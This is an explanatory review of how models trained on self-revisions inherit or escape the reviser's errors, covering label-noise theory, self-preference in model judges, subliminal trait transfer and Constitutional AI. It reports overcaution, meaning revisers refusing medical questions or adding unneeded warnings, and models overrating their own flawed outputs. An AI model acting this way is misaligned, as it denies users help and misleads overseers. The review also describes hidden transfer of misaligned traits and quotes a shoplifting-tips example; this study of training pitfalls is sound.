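A student that imitates the reviser perfectly gives each answer as often as the reviser does, so on average it is only as good as the revisions. A student can do better if the reviser's errors are scattered enough that the good answer to a prompt is still the most common one, and if the student favours common answers over rare ones. A developer can make the student favour common answers by lowering its sampling temperature. Training alone can also have this effect if the student learns the pattern that most examples share without memorising the exceptions.

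The theory comes from research on classification, where a model sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes and some of its training labels are wrong.

### Learning from wrong labels

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections, some of which gave the wrong result. They assume that each yes-or-no label is independently wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. The official has *N* candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

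The right rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, so its expected rate of disagreement is η. A rule that misjudges a fraction *d* of travellers has an expected rate of

η + *d*(1 − 2η)

This is always higher than η, so the right rule should win if there are enough examples. Noise makes the gap between the rules smaller, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect. It follows from Angluin and Laird's proof that

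*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples are enough to find a rule that misjudges at most a fraction ε of travellers, with probability at least 1 − δ. In their example, the official wants to be 98 percent sure of a rule that is right at least 80 percent of the time. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives about 900 examples if 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and about 14,400 if 40 percent are. At 50 percent the labels contain no information, and no number of examples is enough.

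The result changes if one kind of label is wrong more often than the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let a true "yes" become "no" with probability ρ₊ and a true "no" become "yes" with probability ρ₋, where the two add up to less than 1. The classifier that best fits the noisy labels answers "yes" when the true probability of "yes" is above

(1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

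If the two error rates are equal, this threshold stays at 1/2, so the noise doesn't change which label is most probable. If ρ₊ is 0.4 and ρ₋ is 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the classifier clears a traveller who has a 70 percent chance of being a smuggler. Weighting the two kinds of mistake differently during training corrects this. On one artificial dataset, the researchers' methods reached over 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels wrong. Ordinary SFT on revisions doesn't use such weights.

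Errors that depend on the particular input can do more harm. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of input, both of which should have the label "yes". The rare kind makes up 10 percent of the data, and 60 percent of its labels are wrong. The common kind makes up 90 percent, and 48 percent of its labels are wrong. Overall, 49.2 percent of the labels are wrong. But a rule that wrongly assigns "no" to the rare kind disagrees with only 47.2 percent of the labels, so it fits the data better than the correct rule does. For the method to work, the right label has to be the most common one for each kind of input, not only on average.

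With more classes, a learner can tolerate more noise, because the errors are spread over more wrong labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. It proves that certain neural networks approach the best possible classifier as the data grow, if the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 90 percent. If 89 percent of the labels are wrong, the right label still appears 11 percent of the time, and each wrong label appears slightly less than 10 percent of the time.

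Early experiments with image classifiers came close to this limit. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels.

| Images | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | over 90% |
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 85% |
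| Photographs in many classes (ImageNet) | 5 | 70% (right class among the top five guesses) |

Some of the random labels were right by chance, so about 11 of every 101 digit labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. The researchers think the updates from random labels roughly cancel within each batch of training examples, which leaves a small push from the correct labels. When they tested noise that favoured particular wrong classes, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

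The networks still needed many correct examples. To reach 90 percent accuracy on digits, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The noise was also fairly mild, because a wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the particular image.

Networks can also memorise wrong labels. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) describes a widely observed pattern in which networks learn general regularities early in training and memorise individual errors later. A student could likewise become better than the revisions it trains on early in training, then lose that advantage if training went on too long. The paper's method uses a small set of clean labels to correct the rest.

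### Ten possible answers

Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, and the reviser gives the right one with probability 0.4 and each of the nine wrong ones with probability about 0.067. If a student matches these probabilities and samples from them, it is right 40 percent of the time, like the reviser. If it instead always gives its most probable answer, it is always right on this prompt.

Now suppose the reviser still gives the right answer with probability 0.4 but gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. The other eight wrong answers share the remaining 0.1. A student that always gives its most probable answer is then always wrong.

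At a temperature *T* between these extremes, a model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table shows how often the student is right at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Wrong answers at 0.067 each | One wrong answer at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The revisions have the same average quality in both columns, so the mean gain can't show whether a lower temperature will help or hurt.

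This also applies to the invented batch of 1,000 revisions. Suppose the errors are purely random, so that for every prompt the reviser has a 60 percent chance of a better answer, a 25 percent chance of an equal one and a 15 percent chance of a worse one. If all the better revisions of a prompt are the same, a student that learns these probabilities perfectly gives the better answer every time at a temperature close to 0, for a gain of 1.00 instead of 0.30. If the reviser instead fails on the same 150 prompts every time, lowering the temperature leaves the gain at 0.30.

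### Models that outplay their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give a general version of this argument in *Transcendence*. They call any source of training answers an expert, and say that a student transcends its experts if its average reward is higher than the best expert's. They prove that an ideal student sampled at temperature 1 can't do this if the experts contribute equally to every kind of input, because its average reward is the average of theirs.

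The simplest case has one noisy expert, which picks at random from all possible answers with probability ρ and otherwise gives the right one. If there is a single right answer among |*Y*| possible answers, the right one has probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/|*Y*| and each wrong one has probability ρ/|*Y*|. The first column of the table above shows such an expert with ten possible answers and ρ = 2/3. The researchers prove that an ideal student beats this expert at every temperature below some threshold.

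Training on several experts can also help when they make mistakes on different prompts. Suppose one expert is always right on half of the prompts and guesses among ten answers on the rest, while another is always right where the first one guesses and guesses where the first one is right. Each is right 55 percent of the time. A student trained on both experts' answers gives the right answer to every prompt with probability 0.55 and each wrong one with probability 0.05, so its most probable answer is always right. Lowering the student's sampling temperature works like a majority vote among the experts.

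The researchers tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The models saw only lists of moves, with no board and no rules. The models then played 300 games each against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.001, the model limited to 1000 matched Stockfish's first choice on 29.6 percent of moves, up from 22.6 percent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, and much of that gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that a lower temperature removes occasional blunders.

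The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers hypothesize that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In the positions they could compare, the stronger players' games were indeed less varied. The researchers also caution that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond its experts' abilities.

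Some of this improvement may be possible without training. If a reviser's errors come only from the random choice of tokens, running it at a low temperature could remove them. Training can help more when errors come from the draft or the critique, because the student learns from revisions of many drafts, while each run of the reviser depends on only one. A fair test should therefore also compare the student with the reviser and the starting model run at low temperatures.

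### Errors have to be uncorrelated

A majority vote works only if the voters make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this condition for low-temperature sampling, which lets a model surpass the experts it learned from as long as their errors are uncorrelated. The paper calls this skill denoising.

To test this, the researchers created facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of them. About each of the remaining facts, an expert held a randomly chosen false belief. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely output. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to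 that of a single expert.

The number of experts matters because each expert repeats its own false beliefs in every paragraph. A model trained on a single expert would see only that expert's version of each fact, so more paragraphs would not help it find the truth. One model that writes all the revisions could act like a single expert if its errors come from false information in its parameters. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated.

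"A Taxonomy of Transcendence" also describes skill selection, which doesn't depend on errors cancelling out. A model trained on the writing of several experts can surpass all of them if each expert writes more about the subjects they know best, because good answers are then more common in the training data. A developer could try to get the same effect by keeping more revisions on subjects where the reviser is reliable.

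### Strong students with weak teachers

A student may also surpass its teacher because it already knows more. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

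(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 percent, and the larger model 80 percent when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 80 percent. A recovered fraction of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

The larger models consistently did better than their weak teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On language tasks, which the researchers had turned into yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. An extra term in the loss that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. The results were particularly poor on reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. No method for improving the results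 worked consistently in all settings.

Random errors cancelling out can't fully explain these results, because a weak model's mistakes tend to fall on hard examples rather than at random. Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model already has a good internal representation of the task, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to perform. They add that their set-up may make this look easier than it is, because the larger model's pre-training text contained many examples of people doing such tasks well. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) distinguishes two ways a student can improve, by correcting the teacher's wrong labels and by extending what it learns to inputs that the labels cover poorly.

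*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error in classification. The bounds show that the student's performance depends on how well the weak teacher generalises and how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. They also show that too much training can make the student overfit the teacher's mistakes. In regression, where a model predicts numbers instead of classes, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree, under certain assumptions. This result does not guarantee any gain for a student that copies its teacher perfectly, because the two never disagree.

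### How much noise can a language model tolerate?

Evidence from image labels and chess may not carry over to written reasoning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 800 maths problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the attempts that match the answer key more likely. They deliberately put wrong answers in the key.

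The experiment compared two kinds of wrong answer: inactive noise, which the model is very unlikely to produce, and active noise, which the model gave in its own attempts. The table shows the model's average score on six maths tests, which was 24.8 before training.

| Share of wrong answers in the key | Inactive noise | Active noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
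| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model improved even when 70 percent of the answer key was wrong, though it improved much more with a nearly clean key. With 90 percent active noise, it ended up worse than it started. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to format its answers, which would make the model look more tolerant of noise than it is.

In reinforcement learning, inactive noise doesn't teach the model wrong answers, because none of the model's attempts match the wrong answer in the key. But the model also learns nothing from those problems, and with half of the key wrong, it scored almost as low as it did with active noise. Active noise is the closer comparison for SFT on revisions, because SFT trains on every target, including answers the student would never have given, and a reviser's mistakes are answers that a similar model has produced. Still, these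 percentages don't set limits for SFT on revisions, because errors affect training differently in reinforcement learning and SFT.

Early in training, the model improved at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong answer keys, but its progress on those with wrong keys later fell behind. The researchers attribute the early similarity to shared parameters, since what the model learns from correctly marked problems also helps it with the others. Their mathematical account assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong answer in the key, much as in the ten-answer example.

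They used this early phase to repair the answer key. If the model's most common answer to a problem stayed the same and became more frequent over time, they replaced the answer in the key with it. With 50 percent active noise, this raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9. Without repair, using 4,000 problems instead of 800 raised it only to 37.8.

### Where revisions differ from noisy labels

Free text has no fixed set of labels, so votes for the same answer can be split between different wordings. Suppose a reviser gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, in six wordings that each appear 10 percent of the time, and a wrong answer the other 40 percent, always in the same wording. The right answer is more common, but the most probable text is wrong. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable complete text, let alone the most common answer.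 In mathematics, a developer can count final answers, but essays and advice have no obvious equivalent.

Each prompt also usually has only one revision, so there is no majority for the student to learn from on any single prompt. Errors can cancel out only across prompts that the student treats as similar. If a reviser drops a minus sign in 3 of 20 similar algebra problems, the other 17 revisions can teach the student to keep it. But if one revision gives the wrong date for a little-known treaty, the other revisions may not mention that treaty. The developer could generate several revisions for each prompt, but this would take more compute and would help only if the reviser didn't repeat the same wrong date.

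The student is often a copy of the reviser or a closely related model. Burns and colleagues' larger models had knowledge that their teachers lacked, so they could depart from the wrong labels. A student with the same parameters as its reviser has no such advantage and is likely to assign high probability to the same mistakes. If both have learned the wrong date for the treaty, lowering the temperature will only make the student give that date more consistently.

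## Which errors in revisions does the trained model copy?

Whether the trained model copies an error depends largely on whether the error can be predicted from the prompt. Correct examples can outweigh an occasional dropped minus sign, but if the reviser refuses every question about medicines, each further example teaches the model to refuse them too.

### Squared bias and variance

For numerical answers, statisticians separate these two kinds of error with a formula. If the right answer is θ and the reviser's answer is a random number *R*, the expected squared error is

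E[(*R* − θ)²] = (E[*R*] − θ)² + E[(*R* − E[*R*])²]

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which comes from systematic error. It measures how far the reviser's average answer is from the correct one. The second term is the variance, which measures how widely the answers scatter around their average.

Suppose a reviser estimates the driving time between two towns. Its estimates are 10 minutes too long on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, so the expected squared error of one estimate is 10² + 20² = 500. A student that learns to give the average of *n* independent estimates has an expected squared error of 100 + 400/*n*, which is 104 for 100 estimates and 100.04 for 10,000. As *n* grows, the typical error falls from about 22 minutes and approaches 10, because averaging reduces the random error but leaves the 10-minute bias.

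A student that samples at temperature 1 also reproduces the scatter, so after training on 100 estimates its expected squared error is 100 + 400 + 4 = 504. More examples reduce only the 4, which comes from the limited sample. A lower temperature can reduce the 400, but neither change reduces the 100.

Training can also add systematic error that the teacher didn't have. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, study linear regression with more parameters than examples, where each new model trains on the previous model's predictions. They prove that over repeated training the random error shrinks towards zero while the systematic error grows, because each new model misses part of the true pattern. Suppose there are twice as many parameters as examples, the signal and the noise both have strength 1, and the signal lies along one direction in which the data vary 25 times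 as much as in any other. By their formula, one round of training then cuts the random error from 1.04 to 0.55 but raises the systematic error from 0.04 to 0.14. The total error falls, but a larger share of it is systematic. Language models are far more complicated, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

### Errors that follow from the prompt

As a rule of thumb, for text as well as numbers, a student can learn when an error happens if the error is predictable from the prompt. If the error instead depends on random sampling, or on the draft or critique, which the student doesn't see, the student can learn only how often it happens. Even a predictable error may not be learned if the pattern is too rare or too complicated.

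The invented batch of 1,000 revisions illustrates both cases. In the first version, the 150 bad revisions are scattered so that every prompt has the same 15 percent chance of getting one. The second version keeps the earlier split, where the 200 medical questions have all 150 bad revisions and 50 improvements, but every bad revision is now a needless refusal. The table shows what an ideal student would do after training on each version.

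| | Scattered failures | Refusals of medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain of the revisions | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bad answers to medical questions, temperature 1 | 15% | 75% |
| Bad answers to other questions, temperature 1 | 15% | 0% |
| Bad answers to medical questions, temperature close to 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Student's mean gain, temperature close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The low-temperature figures assume that all better revisions of a prompt are the same, all refusals are the same, and the student can't predict which medical questions the reviser would have answered.

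When failures are concentrated in medical questions, a low temperature makes the student refuse all of those questions, and their mean gain falls from −1.25 to −2.00. The overall mean gain still rises from 0.30 to 0.40 because answers to the other questions improve. A developer who checked only the overall mean would miss the decline on medical questions.

### Habits that revisers repeat

Overcaution may well be a systematic error, because a fixed request to find harm implies that there is harm to find. Liu and colleagues showed that asking a model to "find problems" can make it abandon a correct answer. A request to find harm could similarly lead a reviser to add a warning or a moral lecture to a harmless answer.

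A model may also refuse particular subjects. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), Gemini had to mark errors in translations from Yoruba into English, but it refused to respond to seven sentences on sensitive topics. In both the first and fifth rounds, 93 percent of its feedback was in the required format, which suggests that the refusals recurred. If a student model had been trained on them, it could have learned to refuse similar sentences.

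Other habits can appear whatever the prompt is about, which makes them especially easy to learn. Small models trained on their own revisions have sometimes collapsed into emoji and boilerplate. Answers can also grow longer. Earlier research reviewed by Xu and colleagues found that language models acting as judges prefer long answers, so a developer who uses such a judge to choose revisions may also be selecting for padding. In the invented batch, some of the 600 improvements could be padded, since a revision can correct the facts, score better than the original and still be too long. Removing the 150 bad revisions would then leave that padding in the training data.

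Some errors survive because the critic has the same misconception as the author, as expected when one model does both jobs. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the correct translation describes 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first wrote "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". In two rewrites, it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but kept the mistranslation about the rats. A human scored the three versions −11, −12 and −11, where 0 means no errors. GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0, so it found no errors in the final version.

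### Does a model favour its own text?

*Pride and Prejudice* measured this overrating in six models of the time, on translation, mathematics, and writing a text that had to include about 30 given words. Each model produced an answer, gave feedback on it and rewrote it, keeping the rewrite only if it scored the new version higher in its own feedback. In translation, a minor error subtracted one point and a major error five, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score.

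A graduate student checked samples of 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before any rewriting and after ten rounds.

| Model | Self-bias before rewriting | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The models rated their own translations more highly, and an automatic measure rated them as increasingly fluent, but human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

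Part of the increase may come from the rule for keeping rewrites. If a model's scores contain random errors, the rewrites it keeps will tend to be those it scored too highly by chance. The same effect could explain why Llama-2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate translation to 20.9 when it picked the best of 32. Whatever the cause, revisions that a model selects by its own scores are likely to be worse than those scores suggest.

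Later studies tested whether models favour their own text because it is their own or because they judge difficult questions poorly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified, because stronger models often had the better answer. Unjustified preference remained mainly on questions the judge had answered badly itself.

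*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control for cases where a judge had written the worse of two answers, replacing the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. On a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6 percent chance of being better and other models' inferior answers a 32.7 percent chance, so only 4.9 points could be due to favouring its own text. Across the experiments, uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of measured self-preference. Some models still favoured their own answers by 20 points or more on certain tests.

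When a critic misses an error, the error stays in the revision and the student trains on it. The remedy depends on why the critic missed it. If the critic is biased towards its own writing, hiding or changing the author might help. If it lacks the information to identify the correct answer, the developer needs a better-informed critic.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. Each draft broke a simple rule, such as one requiring capital letters throughout, and each proposed edit had been confirmed by a program to fix the problem. Models rejected 15.3 percent of these edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4 percent of the same edits. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95 percent interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so models were not clearly more likely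 to reject edits to their own work. With only 85 drafts, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also used mid-tier models and mechanical rules, and a model might still reject good edits to its style or arguments.

A model may favour text that sounds like a language model wrote it, even if it doesn't favour its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions. Each model preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones in 77 to 95 percent of cases, while people did so in 36 percent. The models' extra preference for their own text averaged 1.9 points over the three kinds of description, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin discloses a competing interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The models all date from 2024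 or earlier.

These results make it harder to find an independent judge. A different model may share the reviser's taste in prose, and a closely related one may share other preferences too. As cited by Żatuchin, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for text from the judge's own model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one model family only for evaluation, but warns that overlap in training data could preserve the bias.

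### Traits that a reader can't see

A student can also acquire a teacher's traits from text that contains no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describe the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
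2. They discard any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student come from the same base model. Researchers have also found it with code and written-out reasoning. Some teachers have passed on misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences.

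Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, the values it computes internally, in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes which digits it writes. Training on those digits gives the student a similar internal shift, and with it the preference for cats. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, almost all of the effect disappeared. Another model represents concepts differently, so training it on the same digits doesn't produce the same shift.

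The working test therefore has to cover patterns the student can predict, even if no reader would notice them. A developer who searches revisions for unwanted words could miss such a pattern.

Self-revision often meets the main condition for subliminal learning, because the reviser and the student tend to come from the same base model. In the closest experiment, from *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favoured a particular animal paraphrased text without changing its meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it.

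A student can't acquire a new trait from a reviser that is exactly like itself, though. If both have the same parameters, they differ only in the reviser's extra input, which includes the instructions to criticise and revise. Those instructions might shift the reviser's activations much as the instruction about cats does. A request to find harm could then make the student more cautious in general, beyond what the content of the revisions would explain. The developer may want some of this extra caution. The experiments with animals don't show how large the change would be.

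The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. It disappeared when they trained all of the parameters. Blank and colleagues likewise found that traits passed to the student only under this kind of training. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the effect also depended on the prompt. A trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about preferences when the conversation opened with the same standing instruction as in training, and in 12.9 percent without that instruction, not far above the 8.9 percent reported for the untrained model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's commercial models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so LoRA may not explain every case.

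*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues) traced the effect to a small share of tokens, those where teachers with different biases would have written different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect. Rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers also usually suppressed it. Constitutional AI draws at random from 16 sets of instructions, which might weaken any trait that comes from only one of them. The random draw would not weaken a tendency that all 16 share, such as caution.

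It is also unclear what the student learns in these experiments. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers usually like the animal being tested, so a student that mentions owls may have picked up the teacher's liking for owls or only the concept of an owl.

### How to tell the two kinds of error apart

A developer can begin by generating a second set of revisions for the same prompts to see whether the same ones fail again. If each of 1,000 prompts has an independent 15 percent chance of failing each time, about 22 or 23 will fail both times. If failures always fall on the same prompts, 150 will.

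Real batches will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the revision of prompt *x* fails. Then

share of prompts that fail twice − (average failure rate)² = variance of *p*(*x*) between prompts

If 8 percent of prompts fail twice and the average failure rate is 15 percent, the variance is 0.08 − 0.0225 = 0.0575. A variance of zero would mean every prompt is equally likely to fail, and a larger variance means the failures depend more on the prompt.

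The second run should start with a new original response and critique, because the effect on training depends on whether the mistake recurs across different drafts. If the developer resamples only the final revision, a mistake caused by one bad draft may recur every time and look systematic.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right. GPT-4 kept the four rats in every version of its translation, and a developer who checked only for consistency would have accepted them. Finding an error like this takes information or knowledge that the reviser lacks, which could come from an answer key, a human expert or a sufficiently different model. In the mouse example, Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 feedback from a separate model that could see the correct translation. The feedback covered where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them. The human score then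 rose from −11 to −2 after one rewrite and to −1 after two.

The developer can then compare the rates of judged failures across prompts grouped by features such as subject, language or length. Medical questions would have a failure rate of about 15 percent in one version of the invented batch and 75 percent in the other. Small groups can differ by chance, so the developer needs enough checked examples in each. If no useful category is obvious, reading the prompts that failed twice may suggest one. The developer could also train a simple classifier to predict failures from the prompts alone. If it does better than chance on new prompts, the student could probably learn the same pattern.

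Grouping the revisions won't reveal a habit that is equally common in every group. To find padding or stock phrases, the developer has to compare the whole set of revisions with the original responses, for example by measuring average length and checking which phrases have become more frequent.

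## What does the supervised stage of Constitutional AI show?

Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI in December 2022. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for this kind of training. The paper's models are now long out of date, so its results are best read as history.

Constitutional AI has two stages, and only the first, supervised stage tests the argument for training on noisy revisions. In that stage, a model learns from revisions through SFT. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model compares pairs of answers, the researchers train a preference model on its choices, and the preference model provides the reward for further training. The researchers intended the supervised stage mainly to shift the model towards harmless answers, so that it would have less to discover during reinforcement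 learning, which would then take less time. Reinforcement learning then made the model considerably more harmless.

### The training data

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts while red teaming, or trying to elicit harmful responses from a model. A pre-trained model generated another 140,335 from examples, for a total of 182,831. The helpful-only model revised its answer to each prompt four times. The researchers sampled everything at temperature 1, so they did nothing at this point to reduce random error.

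Constitutional AI mixed the revisions with two unrevised answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests, then trained a model on the combined data for one epoch (a single pass). Its description of the method mentions no quality filter on the revisions, so poor revisions apparently went into training along with good ones.

It isn't clear which revisions Bai and colleagues trained on. In their introduction, they write that they used the final revised responses, but in their description of the method, they write that they used the revisions from all steps. If they used all four revisions, the training data contained 731,324 of them, which made up 73 percent of the examples. If they used only the last, it contained 182,831, or 40 percent.

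The researchers also trained four models, each on revisions up to and including the first, second, third or fourth. This fits the account in which they used revisions from every step. They don't give scores for these models where they describe them. Comparing the models might have shown whether a model improves as the average quality of the revisions it trains on rises.

### Were the revisions better on average?

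Bai and colleagues scored the original responses and each set of revisions with three preference models trained only on human comparisons: one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness, and one for both. The average harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, while the average helpfulness score fell.

On these prompts, revisions should lose some helpfulness, because a user who asks how to steal gets more help from a list of tips than from advice not to steal. But a helpfulness score would also fall if the model made its revisions vague or refused to discuss the subject. The researchers read samples and found that the revisions were rarely evasive and usually addressed the topic.

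The scores for later revisions need particular caution. The researchers warn that their preference models become less calibrated at higher scores, and later revisions score highest for harmlessness. A preference model is well calibrated if the difference between two answers' scores closely predicts how often people prefer one to the other. A rise between the third and fourth revisions may therefore not correspond to anything a person would notice. In the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made only minor improvements.

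The choice of prompts also made it easier for revision to succeed. A helpful-only model gives few harmless answers to red-team prompts, so there were few that revision could spoil. The researchers didn't revise answers to ordinary requests, so their results don't show whether revising every answer would help.

### Faulty critiques and better revisions

The critiques were much less reliable than the revisions. Bai and colleagues inspected samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and reported that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally more harmless than the original responses.

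They give an example in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The original response recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items such as candy and batteries. The four critiques and revisions then go as follows:

1. The critique objects that the response gives practical advice on committing a crime. The revision advises strongly against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programs.
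2. The critique calls the new response perfect. The revision barely changes it.
3. The critique complains that the response should mention that theft is illegal, although it already does. The revision adds a plea not to commit a crime.
4. The critique objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned children. The revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal.

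The first revision fixed the serious problem. The third critique misdescribed the text, and the fourth led the model to remove a true and relevant fact. The final revision is still far better than the original response, but arguably worse than the first revision. If the researchers had trained only on final revisions, the student would have learned from the version without the legal warning.

The fourth critique probably came from the random choice of principles, because one of Anthropic's principles is about whether a response is suitable for young children. A random draw can also select a principle that doesn't address the response's main fault. If the principle for the theft question had been about sexism, a revision could have followed it and still kept the shoplifting tips. When principles are drawn repeatedly, a later revision may correct a fault that an earlier one missed.

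A developer could avoid needless rewrites by asking for a revision only when an answer seems to need one. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model score its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and revise it only if a score falls below 3. They designed the check partly to save computation and partly to avoid damaging good answers. In the theft example, such a check might have prevented the second revision, since the second critique found nothing wrong. *Reflect* also reports that fine-tuning on the resulting revisions improves a model's alignment with the principles.

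Faulty critiques probably did so little damage partly because the revision request itself tells the model to remove harmful content, which it can do even if the critique is mistaken. Bai and colleagues tested this by asking for some revisions without a critique. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher for harmlessness in smaller models, but only slightly higher in large ones. The researchers kept critiques in their main experiment because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and help it find subtler harms.

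These observations are better evidence about noise in the critiques than about noise in the revisions. Bai and colleagues don't report what share of revisions were worse than the original responses, so we can't compare their failure rate with the 15 percent in the invented batch, or tell from their results how many bad revisions the training data can contain before the student stops improving.

### How the trained model compared with others

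Crowdworkers judged the trained models in conversations where two models each produced a reply and the worker chose the better one. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of their models. They converted these into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 64 percent of comparisons.

The table shows how the model from the supervised stage compared with three others.

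| Compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | Better | Better |
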